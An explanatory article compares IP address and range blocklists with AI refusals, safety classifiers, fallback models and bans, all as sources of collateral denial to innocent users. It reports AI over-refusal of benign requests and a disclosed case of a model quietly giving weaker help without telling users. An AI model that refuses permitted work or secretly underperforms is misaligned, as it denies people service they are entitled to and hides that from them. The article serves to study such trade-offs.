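# IP range blocks and broad AI refusals: how each denies service to innocent users

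## Background: shared addresses, blocklists, refusals and classifiers

An IP blocklist is a list of internet addresses whose traffic a network, mail server or website refuses or restricts, usually because someone has used those addresses to send spam or attack other machines. Companies that offer AI models also restrict use, by training the models to decline certain requests, running automated detectors alongside them, and closing accounts. All of these measures stop some abuse, but they can also cause collateral denial, which means refusing service to someone who did nothing wrong because the rule also covers them.

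*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) describes one such person, who ran into blocks and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs) on every website hosted by Cloudflare, a company that shields sites from attack. The user eventually worked out that many other people shared the same public address, and that one of them was running a spam campaign, which had put the address on many blocklists. Cloudflare advised people in this situation to get a new address by resetting the device or asking their internet provider, but for many customers that is impossible or too expensive.

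When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries because the same knowledge could help someone build a weapon, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). As a result, a student's ordinary biology homework question in 2026 could be passed to a less capable model. An IP range block affects innocent users because they share addresses with a spammer, while this block affected them because they asked about a subject that others could misuse.

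### Addresses and ranges

An IP address is the number the internet uses to deliver data to a device. In IPv4, the older version of the protocol, an address has 32 bits, written as four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 203.0.113.7. An IP range, or prefix, is a run of neighbouring addresses with the same first bits. The range 203.0.113.0/24 covers every address that shares its first 24 bits, which leaves eight bits free and gives 2^8 = 256 addresses. A /16 leaves sixteen bits free and holds 65,536 addresses, so a smaller number after the slash means a larger range. One organisation usually administers a run of neighbouring addresses, which makes it tempting to block the whole range.

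Cloudflare's *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) compares an IP address to a postal address, where any number of people may live at once. Security tools have long used a less accurate comparison, treating an IP address like a mobile phone number, which it makes sense to block after several spam calls.

### Sharing at the same time

In most homes, all the devices share one public address through network address translation (NAT). Each device also has a private address that works only within the home network. When a laptop opens a website, the router replaces the laptop's private address with the public one, assigns the connection a port number, and records which device the port belongs to. The website replies to that port, and the router uses its record to pass the data to the laptop. From outside, the laptop, the phone and the television all have the same address.

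Carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT) repeats this translation at the internet provider, which puts many households behind one public address. Hundreds or even thousands of users share an address, according to Giotsas and Fayed in *One IP address, many users*. The number varies widely. Miller (2025), in *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting*, a thread on a mailing list for North American network engineers, reported between 32 and 256 customers behind most of the affected addresses at one provider. Outside databases had begun to flag those addresses as VPNs or proxies, although Miller could find no service that listed them as sources of abuse. The provider had to move about 10,000 customers in California, Texas and Florida to new addresses within 72 hours.

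Blocking an address shared through CGNAT also blocks subscribers who have no connection to the offender. *Issues with IP Address Sharing* (Ford, Boucadair and colleagues, 2011), a memo for the body that develops internet standards, points out that the devices behind a home router all belong to one subscriber account, so if one of them sends spam, the block affects only the household that owns it. The memo gives the example of a server that temporarily bars an address after several failed logins. If one customer behind a CGNAT repeatedly mistypes a password, another can be refused on their first attempt. A complaint that lists only an address and a time also no longer identifies the subscriber responsible, unless the server recorded the port number.

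Virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies also put many users behind a few addresses, but people generally know when they are using one. The provider decides whether to use CGNAT, and customers often don't know they are behind it.

### Sharing over time

The other kind of sharing is dynamic addressing, in which the provider assigns an address automatically and may later give it to somebody else. Strowes recounts that networks moved towards leasing addresses for limited periods because addresses were scarce and dial-up connections were intermittent. Some leases last so long that customers never notice a change. These addresses are still dynamic because the provider alone controls the assignment, according to the definition in *Methods for Sharing Dynamic IP Address Space Information with Others*, a recommendation from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights messaging abuse.

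APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) gives an example with two users, A and B. User A's address goes onto a blocklist. The provider later assigns that address to user B, who inherits the block. Ramanathan and colleagues looked for networks where devices changed address within a day on average. In such a network, a block may affect the abuser for a day and then affect whoever gets the address next.

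The two kinds of sharing can also combine. A large CGNAT has a pool of public addresses, and one customer's connections may leave through different addresses in it. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, says in *The conundrum that is the modern use of NAT* (2024) that a single spammer can use the entire pool, and before long every address in it is listed. The listings also affect the ISP's other customers, whom Spamhaus calls "innocent victims of their ISP's policy".

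### Scarcity, and what IPv6 changes

IPv4's 32-bit format allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of devices that now need one. The global pool ran out on 3 February 2011, when the central registry allocated its last blocks to the regional registries, and the regional pools later ran out too. A provider that wants more addresses must now buy or lease them. One engineer who replied to Miller said they cost about $35 each and that the price was falling, and thought it inexcusable for a well-funded fibre company to use CGNAT to save that money.

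The shortage is uneven because organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, before most of the world was online. Giotsas and Fayed found the most users per address in large parts of Africa and South Asia, and the fewest in places such as Canada, Australia and Europe. They also found that many networks run CGNAT even though they have more addresses than users, so scarcity alone doesn't explain its use.

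The newer protocol, IPv6, uses 128-bit addresses, so there are enough to give every device its own many times over. Ford and colleagues called it the only lasting way to relieve the pressure to share addresses. It also changes how large a range it is reasonable to block. A /64, the set of IPv6 addresses with the same first 64 bits, contains about 18 billion billion addresses, yet providers often assign a whole /64 to a single household. Blocking a /64 may therefore affect one family, while blocking a single IPv4 address may affect a thousand. Li and Freeman (2020), in *Towards A User-Level Understanding of IPv6 Behavior*, concluded that for security purposes either the full IPv6 address or the /64 gives a better trade-off than an IPv4 address.

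The move to IPv6 is about half done. Google's measurements show that the share of its users connecting over IPv6 reached half for the first time in April 2026. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives 42% by APNIC's own method, which weights each economy by its number of internet users. The Internet Society reports 73% in France and 72% in India, but 10% in Spain, 4% in Egypt and similarly low levels in most African countries. Much of Africa therefore has the heaviest address sharing and the least use of IPv6, which would reduce the need for sharing.

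### What a blocklist does

Blocklist maintainers collect IP addresses that have sent spam, flooded a server with traffic, tried to guess passwords or scanned for weaknesses. Other networks copy the list and check incoming connections against it. A network may block a matching connection or check it further. In a survey of 65 network operators that APNIC published in 2020, 85% used external blocklists, 59% used lists to block traffic directly, and 35% used them to divert traffic to more sophisticated checks.

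*Best Practices for Blocking Clients by IP Address* (Nottingham, 2026), a draft proposal for internet practice, notes that besides single addresses, services block address ranges and addresses associated with a place, sometimes before any abuse has happened. It says these practices can "over-capture" clients.

### How an AI provider says no

The first layer is the model itself. During training, developers reward it for declining harmful requests. It learns a tendency to refuse, with no exact boundary, so it may also decline a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, an error called over-refusal.

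A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller system that scans the exchange and can stop it regardless of how the main model would have answered. Anthropic writes rules that separate blocked content from permitted content, develops training examples from those rules, and trains the classifier on them. A false positive occurs when the classifier blocks content the rules permit, and a false negative occurs when it lets through content they prohibit. Because a false negative in biology could be catastrophic, Anthropic also sets a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier deliberately blocks even though they are very probably benign, such as a student's question.

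Developers can tell from the response when a classifier has stopped a request. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a catch-all. According to the documentation, benign or beneficial work can also trigger the block in every category except the reasoning one. The model's own refusals carry the same "refusal" marker as classifier blocks, according to Anthropic's billing guide, but the category field shows which classifier, if any, was responsible. Anthropic's customer page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user did not type can trigger a block.

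After blocking a request, the system may fall back to a less capable model. The Claude apps do this by default. The user gets a notice and an answer labeled with the substitute model's name, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. The substitute has its own safeguards and may block the request again. Developers who build on the model directly receive only the refusal unless they set up fallback themselves. For some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for the refused request even when the model produced nothing.

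Fallback is a milder denial than no answer, provided the user knows about it. The programmer Simon Willison documented a hidden version. Anthropic disclosed in its technical description of Fable 5 that the model would give less effective help with frontier AI development without notifying the person who asked, so users could not detect the denial and appeal against it. After an outcry, the company apologised and switched to visible fallback.

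The remaining layer is a ban, which applies to the customer rather than to a single request. A provider can ban one person, an organisation whose account serves hundreds of staff, or a product that runs on the model, which cuts off all the product's users. A ban blocks requests on every subject, including harmless ones.

### Three ways to count mistakes

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 10 of them abusive, and applies a rule with these results:

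| | Blocked | Not blocked | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abusive users | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign users | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All users | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of abusive users that the rule blocks (9 of 10, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign users that it blocks (99 of 990, or 10%). Precision is the share of blocked users who were abusive (9 of 108, or about 8%). The operator could truthfully advertise the first two figures even though eleven of every twelve users it blocked were innocent.

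Precision is so low because abusers are rare. If half of the 1,000 users were abusive and the rule performed exactly as before, it would stop 450 abusers and 50 benign users, and precision would be 90%. In general, with catch rate c, false-positive rate f and abusive share b,

precision = cb / (cb + f(1 − b)).

Each of these rates also depends on what the operator counts. If 256 customers share an address and one of them sends spam, blocking the address is one correct decision when the operator counts addresses. If the operator counts people instead, the same block is right about 1 and wrong about 255, a precision of 0.4%. Counts of AI requests can mislead in a similar way, because a classifier that stops very few requests overall may still stop nearly everything one toxicologist asks.

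### The unit of blocking

In each of these cases, the operator has evidence, or a fear, about someone in a group and applies a rule that affects everyone in it. This can happen to websites as well as visitors. Cloudflare describes a case that the European Court of Human Rights considered in 2020, about a site that became inaccessible in Russia only because it shared an IP address with a site on a block order. The court held that this arbitrarily interfered with the owner's rights.

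The units on the two sides can be set next to each other:

| Internet blocking | AI safeguards | Who else may be inside |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Account | Other customers behind the address; colleagues or end users behind the account |
| Range | Subject | Customers at neighbouring addresses; people with ordinary questions about the subject |
| Country | Country | Everyone else who lives there |

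This pairing is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt parts of it. An account often belongs to one person, so it is more like a home IP address before CGNAT than an address shared by 256 customers. A subject is even less like an IP range, because it groups questions rather than people. The student can ask about history a minute later and get the best model available, while the customer behind a listed address may lose access to every site that relies on the list, whatever they wanted to do there.

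## Why blocklist operators block whole ranges

The operator of a blocklist decides which addresses to list, and the networks that use the list (tens of thousands, for a popular one) block traffic from them. Operators widen a listing from one address to a range for three reasons: abusers move between neighbouring addresses, bad addresses cluster, and innocent customers who lose service may push their provider to deal with the abuse.

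### From a listing to a refusal

Most email blocklists work through the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn names into addresses. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) dates the first public list of this kind to 1997 and reports that more than 700 were operating by 2012. The memo describes what an anti-spam research group considered good practice, and nobody is required to follow it.

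Suppose a computer at 203.0.113.7 sends a message to a spam trap, a mailbox that exists only to attract spam. The list operator adds the address to the list. When the same computer later contacts a mail server that uses the list, the server reverses the four numbers, attaches the list's domain name and looks up 7.113.0.203.dnsbl.example.com. The lookup returns a code, usually 127.0.0.2, if the address is listed, and a "no such name" error if it isn't. The server can then reject a message from a listed address, mark it as possible spam, or count the listing as one factor in a score. Some networks instead load the list into their routers, which then drop all traffic from those addresses, including web traffic.

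Blocklist operators can list a range with the same system they use for single addresses. If an operator enters 203.0.113.0/24 instead of 203.0.113.7, the lookup returns the same code for all 256 addresses in the range. Unless the operator uses a separate code for ranges, the mail server can't determine from the code whether anyone saw abuse from the specific address it looked up.

Lewis and Sergeant hold the network that refuses mail responsible, because a list has no effect unless a network uses it. But a network that rejects mail automatically leaves much of the decision to the list's operator. Several operators closing down a list have marked the entire internet as listed, sometimes without warning, to make networks stop querying it. A network that kept using such a list could reject all its incoming mail.

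### Abusers who change address

A spammer who rents 256 addresses can switch to another each time a network blocks one. Blocking the whole range prevents this, and if the spammer is the only tenant, no innocent user is affected.

SPEWS, the Spam Prevention Early Warning System, an anonymous blocklist of the early 2000s, worked partly on this principle. Its Level 1 list covered ranges that its operators believed spammers owned outright. They would add a range that a known spammer had just bought even if it had not yet sent spam, and they expected "close to zero collateral damage", according to SPEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions, Comments and Answers*.

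IPv6 strengthens the case for listing ranges. Windows and macOS already change the address they use for outgoing connections from time to time, and engineers have seriously suggested using a new address for every connection. ISC, which maintains the DNS software BIND, points out in a blog post that malware could do the same, which would make a list of single addresses useless almost at once. ISC predicts that lists will move to prefixes. A prefix block can still be narrow if it covers only one household's /64.

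Blocklist operators have trouble knowing where an abuser's range ends. In December 2002 a provider complained on the North American network engineers' mailing list that SPEWS had listed a /19, which is 8,192 addresses, because one address hosted a website advertised in spam. No server in the range could send mail to networks that used the list. Michael Dillon, whom Lee quotes in *RE* (2002), blamed poor records. He imagined a tool that would trace an offending address through directories, from the global registry to the regional one, the provider, and finally the customer who held it. He thought SPEWS could then tell which neighbours were tainted and would stop using such crude methods. That may have been too generous to SPEWS, which had another reason for listing neighbours.

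### Bad neighbourhoods

Many of the machines that send spam or scan for weaknesses have been hijacked without their owners' knowledge. In *Using uncleanliness to predict future botnet addresses*, Collins, Shimeall and colleagues argued that a machine's risk of being hijacked depends mainly on how well administrators maintain its network. Automated attacks try every address they can reach, so a network with no firewall and no record of its own computers will keep losing machines to them. The researchers called this tendency "uncleanliness" and predicted that hijacked machines would cluster in certain networks and keep appearing there.

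To test for bunching, the researchers took 621,861 addresses of bots, which are hijacked computers under an attacker's remote control, and counted how many blocks of a given size contained them. They did the same for 1,000 random samples of equal size, drawn from 47 million addresses that had recently contacted a large network. The bots occupied fewer blocks than the random addresses, as did spammers, scanners and phishing sites. The pattern also lasted for months, as a list of just 186 bots from May 2006 helped predict which ranges would contain bots, spammers and scanners that October. The list did not predict phishing sites, but earlier phishing sites did.

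Collins and colleagues then worked out what would have happened if the large network had spent two weeks in October blocking those 186 addresses or the ranges around them. They counted the outside addresses that contacted the network and fell inside each block:

| Range blocked around each bot | Hostile | Innocent | Unknown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The address alone (/32) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 addresses (/28) | 18 | 0 | 60 |
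| 64 addresses (/26) | 81 | 1 | 200 |
| 256 addresses (/24) | 287 | 35 | 708 |

The researchers classed an address as hostile if it appeared in one of their reports of bots, spam, scanning or phishing. They classed it as innocent if it appeared in none of those reports and had exchanged data with the network normally. The rest, classed as unknown, had connected without exchanging any data, and many of them looked like slow scanners.

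After five months, blocking the exact addresses on the old list would have caught one hostile address, while blocking the /24 ranges around them would have caught 287. Of the addresses in those ranges that the researchers could classify, 89% were hostile. Widening the blocks from /26 to /24 added 206 of the hostile addresses and 34 of the 35 innocent ones. An operator who wanted to spare innocent users could have stopped at /26, but would have missed most of the abuse.

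This is good evidence for range blocks, but it comes from a network in an unusually favourable position. About 70% of the listed bots were in Turkey, and only 1,030 of the 44,288 addresses in the blocked /24s contacted the network. Few innocent people lost anything because few had a reason to use the network. An online shop in Istanbul that blocked the same ranges would probably turn away many more customers. The test also counted addresses instead of people, and it classed the unwitting owners of hijacked computers as hostile.

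### Listing innocent customers on purpose

So far the innocent neighbours have been a by-product. Some operators have listed them precisely because they would complain.

According to Lee, who followed SPEWS but did not speak for it, SPEWS first listed the spammer's own range. If the provider did nothing, SPEWS extended the listing to neighbouring ranges, then to larger ones, and finally to the whole provider. At each step, more customers had a reason to complain to the provider or leave it. The aim was to stop a provider from hosting spammers in one part of its network while selling respectable service from another. Lee liked the idea of holding the whole provider accountable.

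Steven J. Sobol, quoted in a reply titled *Re* (2002), argued that blocking whole ranges works on the principle that a provider pays more attention to customers than to strangers. Sobol would have escalated only after trying every other way to get the provider to act. The person replying accepted the idea "in spirit" but wanted careful criteria for when to use it.

In practice the criteria could be loose. *SPEWS?* (2002) is an account by an operator who had been slow to remove a spamming customer but had removed him. The customer held 32 addresses (a /27), but SPEWS listed all 256 in the surrounding /24, including 224 that were not his. When the operator objected in the SPEWS discussion newsgroup, the answer was more or less that punishing bystanders was acceptable as long as the provider noticed and fixed the problem.

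SPEWS published a list of ranges that spammers owned and a Level 2 list, which added anyone it considered friendly to spammers or highly suspicious. It admitted that Level 2 would probably include some non-spammers and might exert "a bit of pressure", but said that pressure was not really the point. It also called collateral damage rare. The listing of the web host Interland is hard to reconcile with that claim. Interland had hosted almost 100 spam sites over time, and anti-spam groups said that it ignored their complaints. SPEWS listed all of Interland's addresses. According to ClickZ's *When Spam Policing Gets Out of Control*, networks that used SPEWS shut out all 400,000 of the host's legitimate customers until the listing ended. The listing did get the attention of Interland's management.

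By January 2007 some admirers of SPEWS suspected that it was dead and launched a successor, the Anonymous Postmasters Early Warning System (APEWS). In its launch announcement, APEWS (2007) promised a team of operators in place of what had seemed to be "a one man show", and said that the public would never hear from APEWS again.

Other lists rejected the method. When someone described SPEWS-like escalation as standard practice for many blocklists, a Spamhaus representative replied in *williams spamhaus blacklist* that this was not at all accurate for its main list of spam sources. The representative said that list did not, as a rule, extend listings to a provider's other customers or block whole providers.

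### UCEPROTECT and the network-wide list

UCEPROTECT escalates its listings by formula. Its Level 1 list contains single addresses. Level 2 lists ranges within a provider's allocation once the number of Level 1 addresses there passes a threshold, according to Intra2net's *Results for dnsbl-2.uceprotect.net* (2026), a page of weekly blocklist statistics. Level 3 covers every address in an autonomous system, which is a network, often an entire provider, that manages its own routing under a single number.

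A customer of the hosting company Linode quoted the Level 3 rule in *How to rectify UCEPROTECT-Level 3 listing of IP addresses*, a question on the company's forum. UCEPROTECT calculates a score:

score = 100,000 × (Level 1 impacts in the network / total addresses in the network).

An "impact" is a mark for abuse against an address in the network. In the version of the rule that Linode's customer quoted, UCEPROTECT lists the whole network once its score reaches 50, provided there have been at least 50 impacts in the past seven days. UCEPROTECT can therefore list a network of 100,000 addresses after 50 impacts in a week, or one for every 2,000 addresses. Linode's score was 181.3. Intra2net's *Results for dnsbl-3.uceprotect.net* (2026) gives a different rule, which requires more than 100 addresses and at least 0.2% of the network to be on Level 1. That is four times the share in the customer's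 version, if each impact comes from a different address.

A listed range need not contain many abusive addresses. Timur Gok, a business customer of the British provider Glide, complained in *Non-Efficacious Use of UCEPROTECT RBL data in RIPEstat* (2023) that one address can collect many impacts. By his account, a single abusive address had put all of Glide, which has more than 350,000 customers, on Level 3. Gok agreed that Glide should have dealt with that address. In another forum thread, *uceprotect.net has us blacklisted?*, a user reported that UCEPROTECT had listed 92,160 addresses because of complaints about 316 of them, or about 290 others for each address that drew a complaint.

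Wider listings seem to rest on less evidence, judging by Intra2net's figures. Level 3, the wider listing, had a 55% overlap with Spamhaus's combined list over seven weeks in spring 2026, while Level 2 had an 80% overlap over the following seven weeks. Agreement between lists doesn't prove that either is right, but a listing that other operators can't confirm from their own data is more likely to block an innocent user.

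### The case for the operators

Much of list operators' defence is that networks choose whether and how to use their lists. Claus von Wolfhausen, UCEPROTECT's technical director, openly called Level 3 a "boycottlist" when network engineers argued about it in May 2009. He pointed out that the website explained how the list worked and that even the downloadable file carried large warnings (von Wolfhausen, 2009). The site described the list as being for "HARDLINERS" and said that blocking mail with it would probably harm innocent users. In the thread *UCEProtect Level 3*, which began with Apple (2009), he said that UCEPROTECT could not be responsible for what its users did. He also recommended gentler uses, such as holding back messages from listed networks for two hours to see whether the sender turned up on other lists.

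The subscribers claim a right to refuse mail. SPEWS argued that its members' mail servers were private property and that nobody has a right to send messages to them. It compared its list to a nightclub bouncer's list of past trespassers and likely troublemakers. The operator of spambag.org, a smaller list, made the same argument in his *FAQ*. He refused to exempt well-behaved customers of a listed provider, conceding that this "may be unfair", because every other customer would then ask for the same exemption.

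Providers also have an incentive to leave spammers alone, because removing one means losing a paying customer and employing staff to read complaints, while the harm from the spam falls on other networks. One blocklist operator gave this as the reason for listing the whole of DigitalOcean, a large hosting company. In a reply that a customer posted under the title *entire do subnet was marked as blacklisted*, the operator reported thousands of attacks an hour from DigitalOcean's network, said the company reacted to none of its abuse reports, and said the block would stay until that changed. *UCEPROTECT DNSBL possibly abusive practice and RIPEStat Blacklist entries widget* (Bukauskas, 2021) reproduces a notice in which UCEPROTECT tells innocent customers that they are not responsible for the abuse but have chosen a provider that is too slow to act.

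The argument about incentives is the strongest of these, because it identifies a real failure that blocking single addresses does nothing to correct. But there is little evidence that pressure on providers corrects it. Contabo, another hosting company, found its addresses on Level 3 after UCEPROTECT changed its policy, and made changes to comply, according to its *Why is My IP Address Blacklisted by UCEPROTECT?*. Interland's managers also took notice. Both providers reacted to a list, but neither case shows that abuse fell. And when a list includes a great many providers, each of them can ignore it. The accepted answer to Linode's customer was that there was no real solution and that most people on the forum thought UCEPROTECT was a scam.

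### What the guidance allows, and what critics object to

Lewis and Sergeant declined to judge any operator's criteria for listing. They wrote that there was "nothing wrong" with collateral damage, since some mail administrators may want a list that strict. But they said an operator must disclose how broad and aggressive its listings are, and must not add entries that fall outside its published criteria. They also said that listings should be temporary, and that a network using a list must understand its policies and should test the list on its own mail before relying on it.

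UCEPROTECT meets the demand for disclosure fairly well but does worse on charging for removal. Gok cited a fee of 449 Swiss francs for the express removal of a network. Lewis and Sergeant forbid charging for removal, which they thought came dangerously close to a protection racket. The fee is especially relevant to range blocks because it gives an operator a financial reason to list more networks than the evidence supports. RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East, had used UCEPROTECT's data in a public information tool. In 2022 it replaced that feature with ten lists that did not include UCEPROTECT.

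Disclosure to subscribers does not help the senders and recipients of blocked mail. The sender has a contract with an internet provider and the recipient has one with a mailbox provider, but neither has one with the list operator, and the sender has none with the network that refuses the message. D'Arcy Cain, who took part in the 2009 discussion, had lost contact with some networks because another customer of the same huge provider had apparently sent spam. Cain understood the purpose of the list but called it "too broad of a brush".

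Each party can tell people in Cain's position that the block is someone else's responsibility. SPEWS's *Why was I referred to this website?*, a page for people whose mail had bounced, told them that the receiving network had deliberately chosen to reject it. That network could answer that it was following the list. Contabo tells its customers that it has no influence over removal. The sender can only complain to the provider or leave it, which is what a pressure list is meant to make customers do. But the operators' argument holds only if customers can tell a careless provider from a careful one before signing up and can afford to move afterwards.

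Subscribers also may not know what they have chosen. An engineer in the 2009 thread blamed inexpensive anti-spam appliances that let an administrator switch on a blocklist by ticking a box, with little or no explanation of what the list contained. SPEWS argued that its members answered to their own users, who would object to losing mail they valued. Those objections are a weak check, because the bounce message goes to the sender and the recipient may never learn that anyone wrote.

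A blocklist that lists addresses too broadly can lose users. Another operator in the thread had dropped UCEPROTECT from most of its systems after Level 2 twice listed most of the addresses that Cablevision, an American cable company, used for its internet customers. Suresh Ramasubramanian asked whether any mail provider of significant size used UCEPROTECT at all. If few networks use a list to reject mail, its listings harm far fewer people than the number of listed addresses suggests, but they also put little pressure on providers.

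### Blocks on destinations

Governments and courts use address blocks to stop traffic to an address rather than from it. They order internet providers to stop carrying customers' traffic to the address of an unlawful website. Every other site at that address becomes unreachable too, as happened in the Russian case that reached the European Court of Human Rights.

In late August 2022 an Austrian court ordered providers to block 11 of Cloudflare's addresses to stop 14 websites that copyright holders accused of infringement. Thousands of other websites became unreachable in Austria over two days. Nobody had warned Cloudflare, whose engineers first attributed the complaints to a partial internet outage, according to Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022).

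Many sites can share an address because a browser includes the site's name in its request, which lets one server host any number of them. Cloudflare looked up about 255 million website names and found that they used only about 16 million addresses. The sharing is very uneven: 20% of the names, about 51 million, could be reached through fewer than ten addresses, while 44% of the addresses had a single name in the data. A court that picks an address without checking might block one website or several million.

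Russia has relied on this method for years. The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak non-profit whose figures Cloudflare quotes, found that Russia was blocking 6,522,629 internet resources on 28 June 2017, and that the authorities had not meant to block 97% of them. Italy and Spain have more recently used address blocks against pirated football broadcasts.

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this objection because its business depends on putting many customers behind the same addresses, but the objection is technically sound. A provider can instead block the site's name, either by refusing to look it up in the DNS or by cutting off connections that request it. Both methods leave other sites at the address reachable. Providers often block the address anyway because most of their equipment can already do it and it takes the least effort.

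The reasons for blocking ranges of senders apply poorly to destinations. A website can change its address, as a spammer can, but the new address may also host thousands of unrelated sites. Sharing an address with a pirate site is no evidence of piracy when a hosting company assigned the address to both. A block could conceivably put pressure on the host, but a host that receives no notice of the order can't respond to it. In Austria, providers had to obey a court order rather than choosing to subscribe to a list. Visitors to the blocked sites saw only a failed connection, with no indication of who had caused it or why.

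## How many innocent users an address block hits

Blocklist operators have variously described the collateral damage from their listings as close to zero and as probable. The damage is hard to measure because a network that refuses a connection has only an IP address, which doesn't show how many people use it. Researchers have had to measure it indirectly, such as by counting file-sharing programs behind listed addresses or by using records from companies like Google and Facebook, which can distinguish the accounts at an address.

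### Shared addresses on public blocklists

Ramanathan and colleagues collected 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020, which together listed 2.2 million addresses. They then looked for addresses that several people were using at once and addresses that passed quickly from one customer to the next.

They found the first kind through BitTorrent, a network in which people's computers exchange files directly. Each BitTorrent program uses a port at its owner's public address and, on request, sends the addresses and ports of other programs. The researchers' crawler collected 48.7 million addresses this way. Two ports at an address could mean two users, or one user whose program had changed port. The crawler therefore contacted every known port at each such address and counted the address as shared only if programs with different identifiers answered from different ports. It confirmed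 2 million shared addresses, of which 29,700 were on blocklists.

To study how users share addresses over time, the researchers used 16 months of logs from RIPE Atlas, a project that places small measuring devices on customers' internet connections. The logs show which address each device had whenever it connected. Of 15,703 devices, 629 changed address about once a day, and the researchers assumed that the whole /24 around each address those devices used was dynamic. Those ranges contained 22,700 listed addresses.

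About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one of the shared addresses, and 53% contained at least one of the dynamic ones. These percentages sound worse than they are, because one address is enough for a list to be counted. The shared and the dynamic addresses each made up little more than 1% of all listed addresses.

The crawler found only two users at 68.5% of the listed shared addresses, fewer than ten at 97.8%, and no more than 78 at any address. Two BitTorrent programs may well belong to one household, so some of these blocks may have affected nobody outside the abuser's home. But the crawler counted only people running BitTorrent at the time, and an address with two of them might have had hundreds of other customers behind it. The counts are therefore lower bounds, and probably very low ones for large CGNATs. The RIPE Atlas devices are mostly in Europe and North America, so the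 study also missed most dynamic addresses elsewhere.

Blocklists removed dynamic addresses after three days on average and shared addresses after ten, compared with nine days for all addresses. Three days is still long in a network that reassigns addresses daily. Some reused addresses stayed listed for all 44 days of the second collection period, so the real maximum may be higher. According to the study's summary, a listing can affect as many as 78 users for as many as 44 days, but the address with 78 users was not necessarily listed for 44 days.

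Blocklists harm users only when networks act on them. Ramanathan and colleagues also surveyed 65 network operators, 59% of whom used blocklists to block traffic directly. On average, operators subscribed to two paid lists and ten public ones, so an innocent user's address could appear on any of about a dozen lists that a given network uses. Only 34 operators answered the questions about address reuse; 26 of them thought that dynamic addressing made blocklists less accurate, and 19 thought the same of CGNAT. Some operators overrode the lists for ranges they believed to be dynamic, and one checked its own addresses against blocklists before giving them to new customers. The respondents were volunteers from engineers' mailing lists, so they may be better informed than operators in general.

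### Abuse and legitimate use at the same address

An address can have many users and still send a particular website nothing but abuse. Google could check how often that happens. *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, by Thomas, Amira and colleagues, covers 45 million IPv4 addresses that six Google services reported for abuse during two weeks in April 2015. The abuse included spam sent to Gmail, bulk registration of fake accounts, fake likes on YouTube and spam comments. For each address and day, the researchers recorded how much of the activity the service had flagged as abusive.

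They found that 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate activity. Some of it came from other people behind the same address, and some came from the owners of hijacked computers, who were using Google normally while malware ran on the same machine. These owners are innocent too, but blocking them at least cuts off the machine causing the abuse.

The mix of abusive and innocent use at an address depended on the kind of abuse. Of the addresses used to register fake accounts, 69% were used to register only fake ones, presumably because people rarely open a new account and two strangers behind one address seldom do so on the same day. Only 5% of the addresses that hosted malware hosted nothing else, because attackers had mostly broken into ordinary websites.

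Blocking only the top 1% of abusive addresses could be efficient, because they produced between 48% and 82% of each service's abuse. But they were more likely than other abusive addresses to carry legitimate activity as well. Addresses that carried only abuse accounted for between 16% and 49% of the abuse at each service, so a rule that blocked only those would have missed at least half of the abuse at every service.

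Blocks also went out of date quickly. Sixty-six percent of the addresses were abusive on only one of the 14 days, and devices in daily use had an average of 20 addresses in that time.

Google's data gave little support for blocking ranges. In the median /24 with at least one abusive address, 15% of the addresses Google saw were abusive. Thomas and colleagues recommended tracking the reputation of individual addresses instead. Collins and colleagues found much stronger support for range blocks, but on a network with few legitimate visitors from those ranges. Google has users almost everywhere, so its result is the better guide for a service with a worldwide audience.

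The researchers also tested what would happen if one Google service blocked the addresses that another had reported. An average service would have caught 14% of its abuse this way. But the registration service would have turned away 6% to 16% of legitimate new users, depending on whose reports it used. The true figures may be lower, because some of those users may have been abusers whom Google had not detected. Public blocklists work similarly, in that evidence from a spam trap can lead an unrelated website to refuse a visitor. An address may have one set of customers who use YouTube and another who are opening accounts, so abuse by the first set doesn't reliably predict abuse by the second.

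The study is more than a decade old. It took each service's verdicts at face value, and one of its six sources, failed CAPTCHAs, is weak evidence of abuse. Its 62% figure refers to addresses and doesn't show how many innocent people were behind them.

### Blocking today on yesterday's evidence

Li and Freeman came closer to counting people. They used random samples of the requests that logged-in users sent to Facebook in April 2020, together with Facebook's own labels for abusive accounts, and simulated a simple blocking policy:

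1. On day n, calculate what share of the accounts at each address were abusive.
2. Choose a threshold, and select every address whose share is above it.
3. On day n+1, count how many abusive accounts and how many benign users appear at the selected addresses.

Nobody lost access, because this was a calculation on past data. With the threshold at 0%, a single abusive account is enough to block an address. With a threshold of 10%, a block requires abusive accounts to make up more than a tenth of the accounts there. The strictest version blocks an address only if every account on it was abusive. Each threshold produces a catch rate and a false-positive rate, and plotting all the pairs gives a trade-off curve. The main points on the curves were:

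| What is blocked | Abusive share on day n | Abusive accounts caught | Benign users hit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| IPv4 address | Any | 65.8% | 27.1% |
| IPv4 address | Over 10% | 9.7% | 0.16% |
| IPv6 /64 | Any | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| IPv6 /64 | Over 10% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| IPv6 /64 | All | 4.2% | 0.01% |
| Full IPv6 address | Any | 14.3% | 0.9% |
| Full IPv6 address | Over 10% | 13.0% | 0.01% |
| Full IPv6 address | All | 7.6% | 0.0009% |

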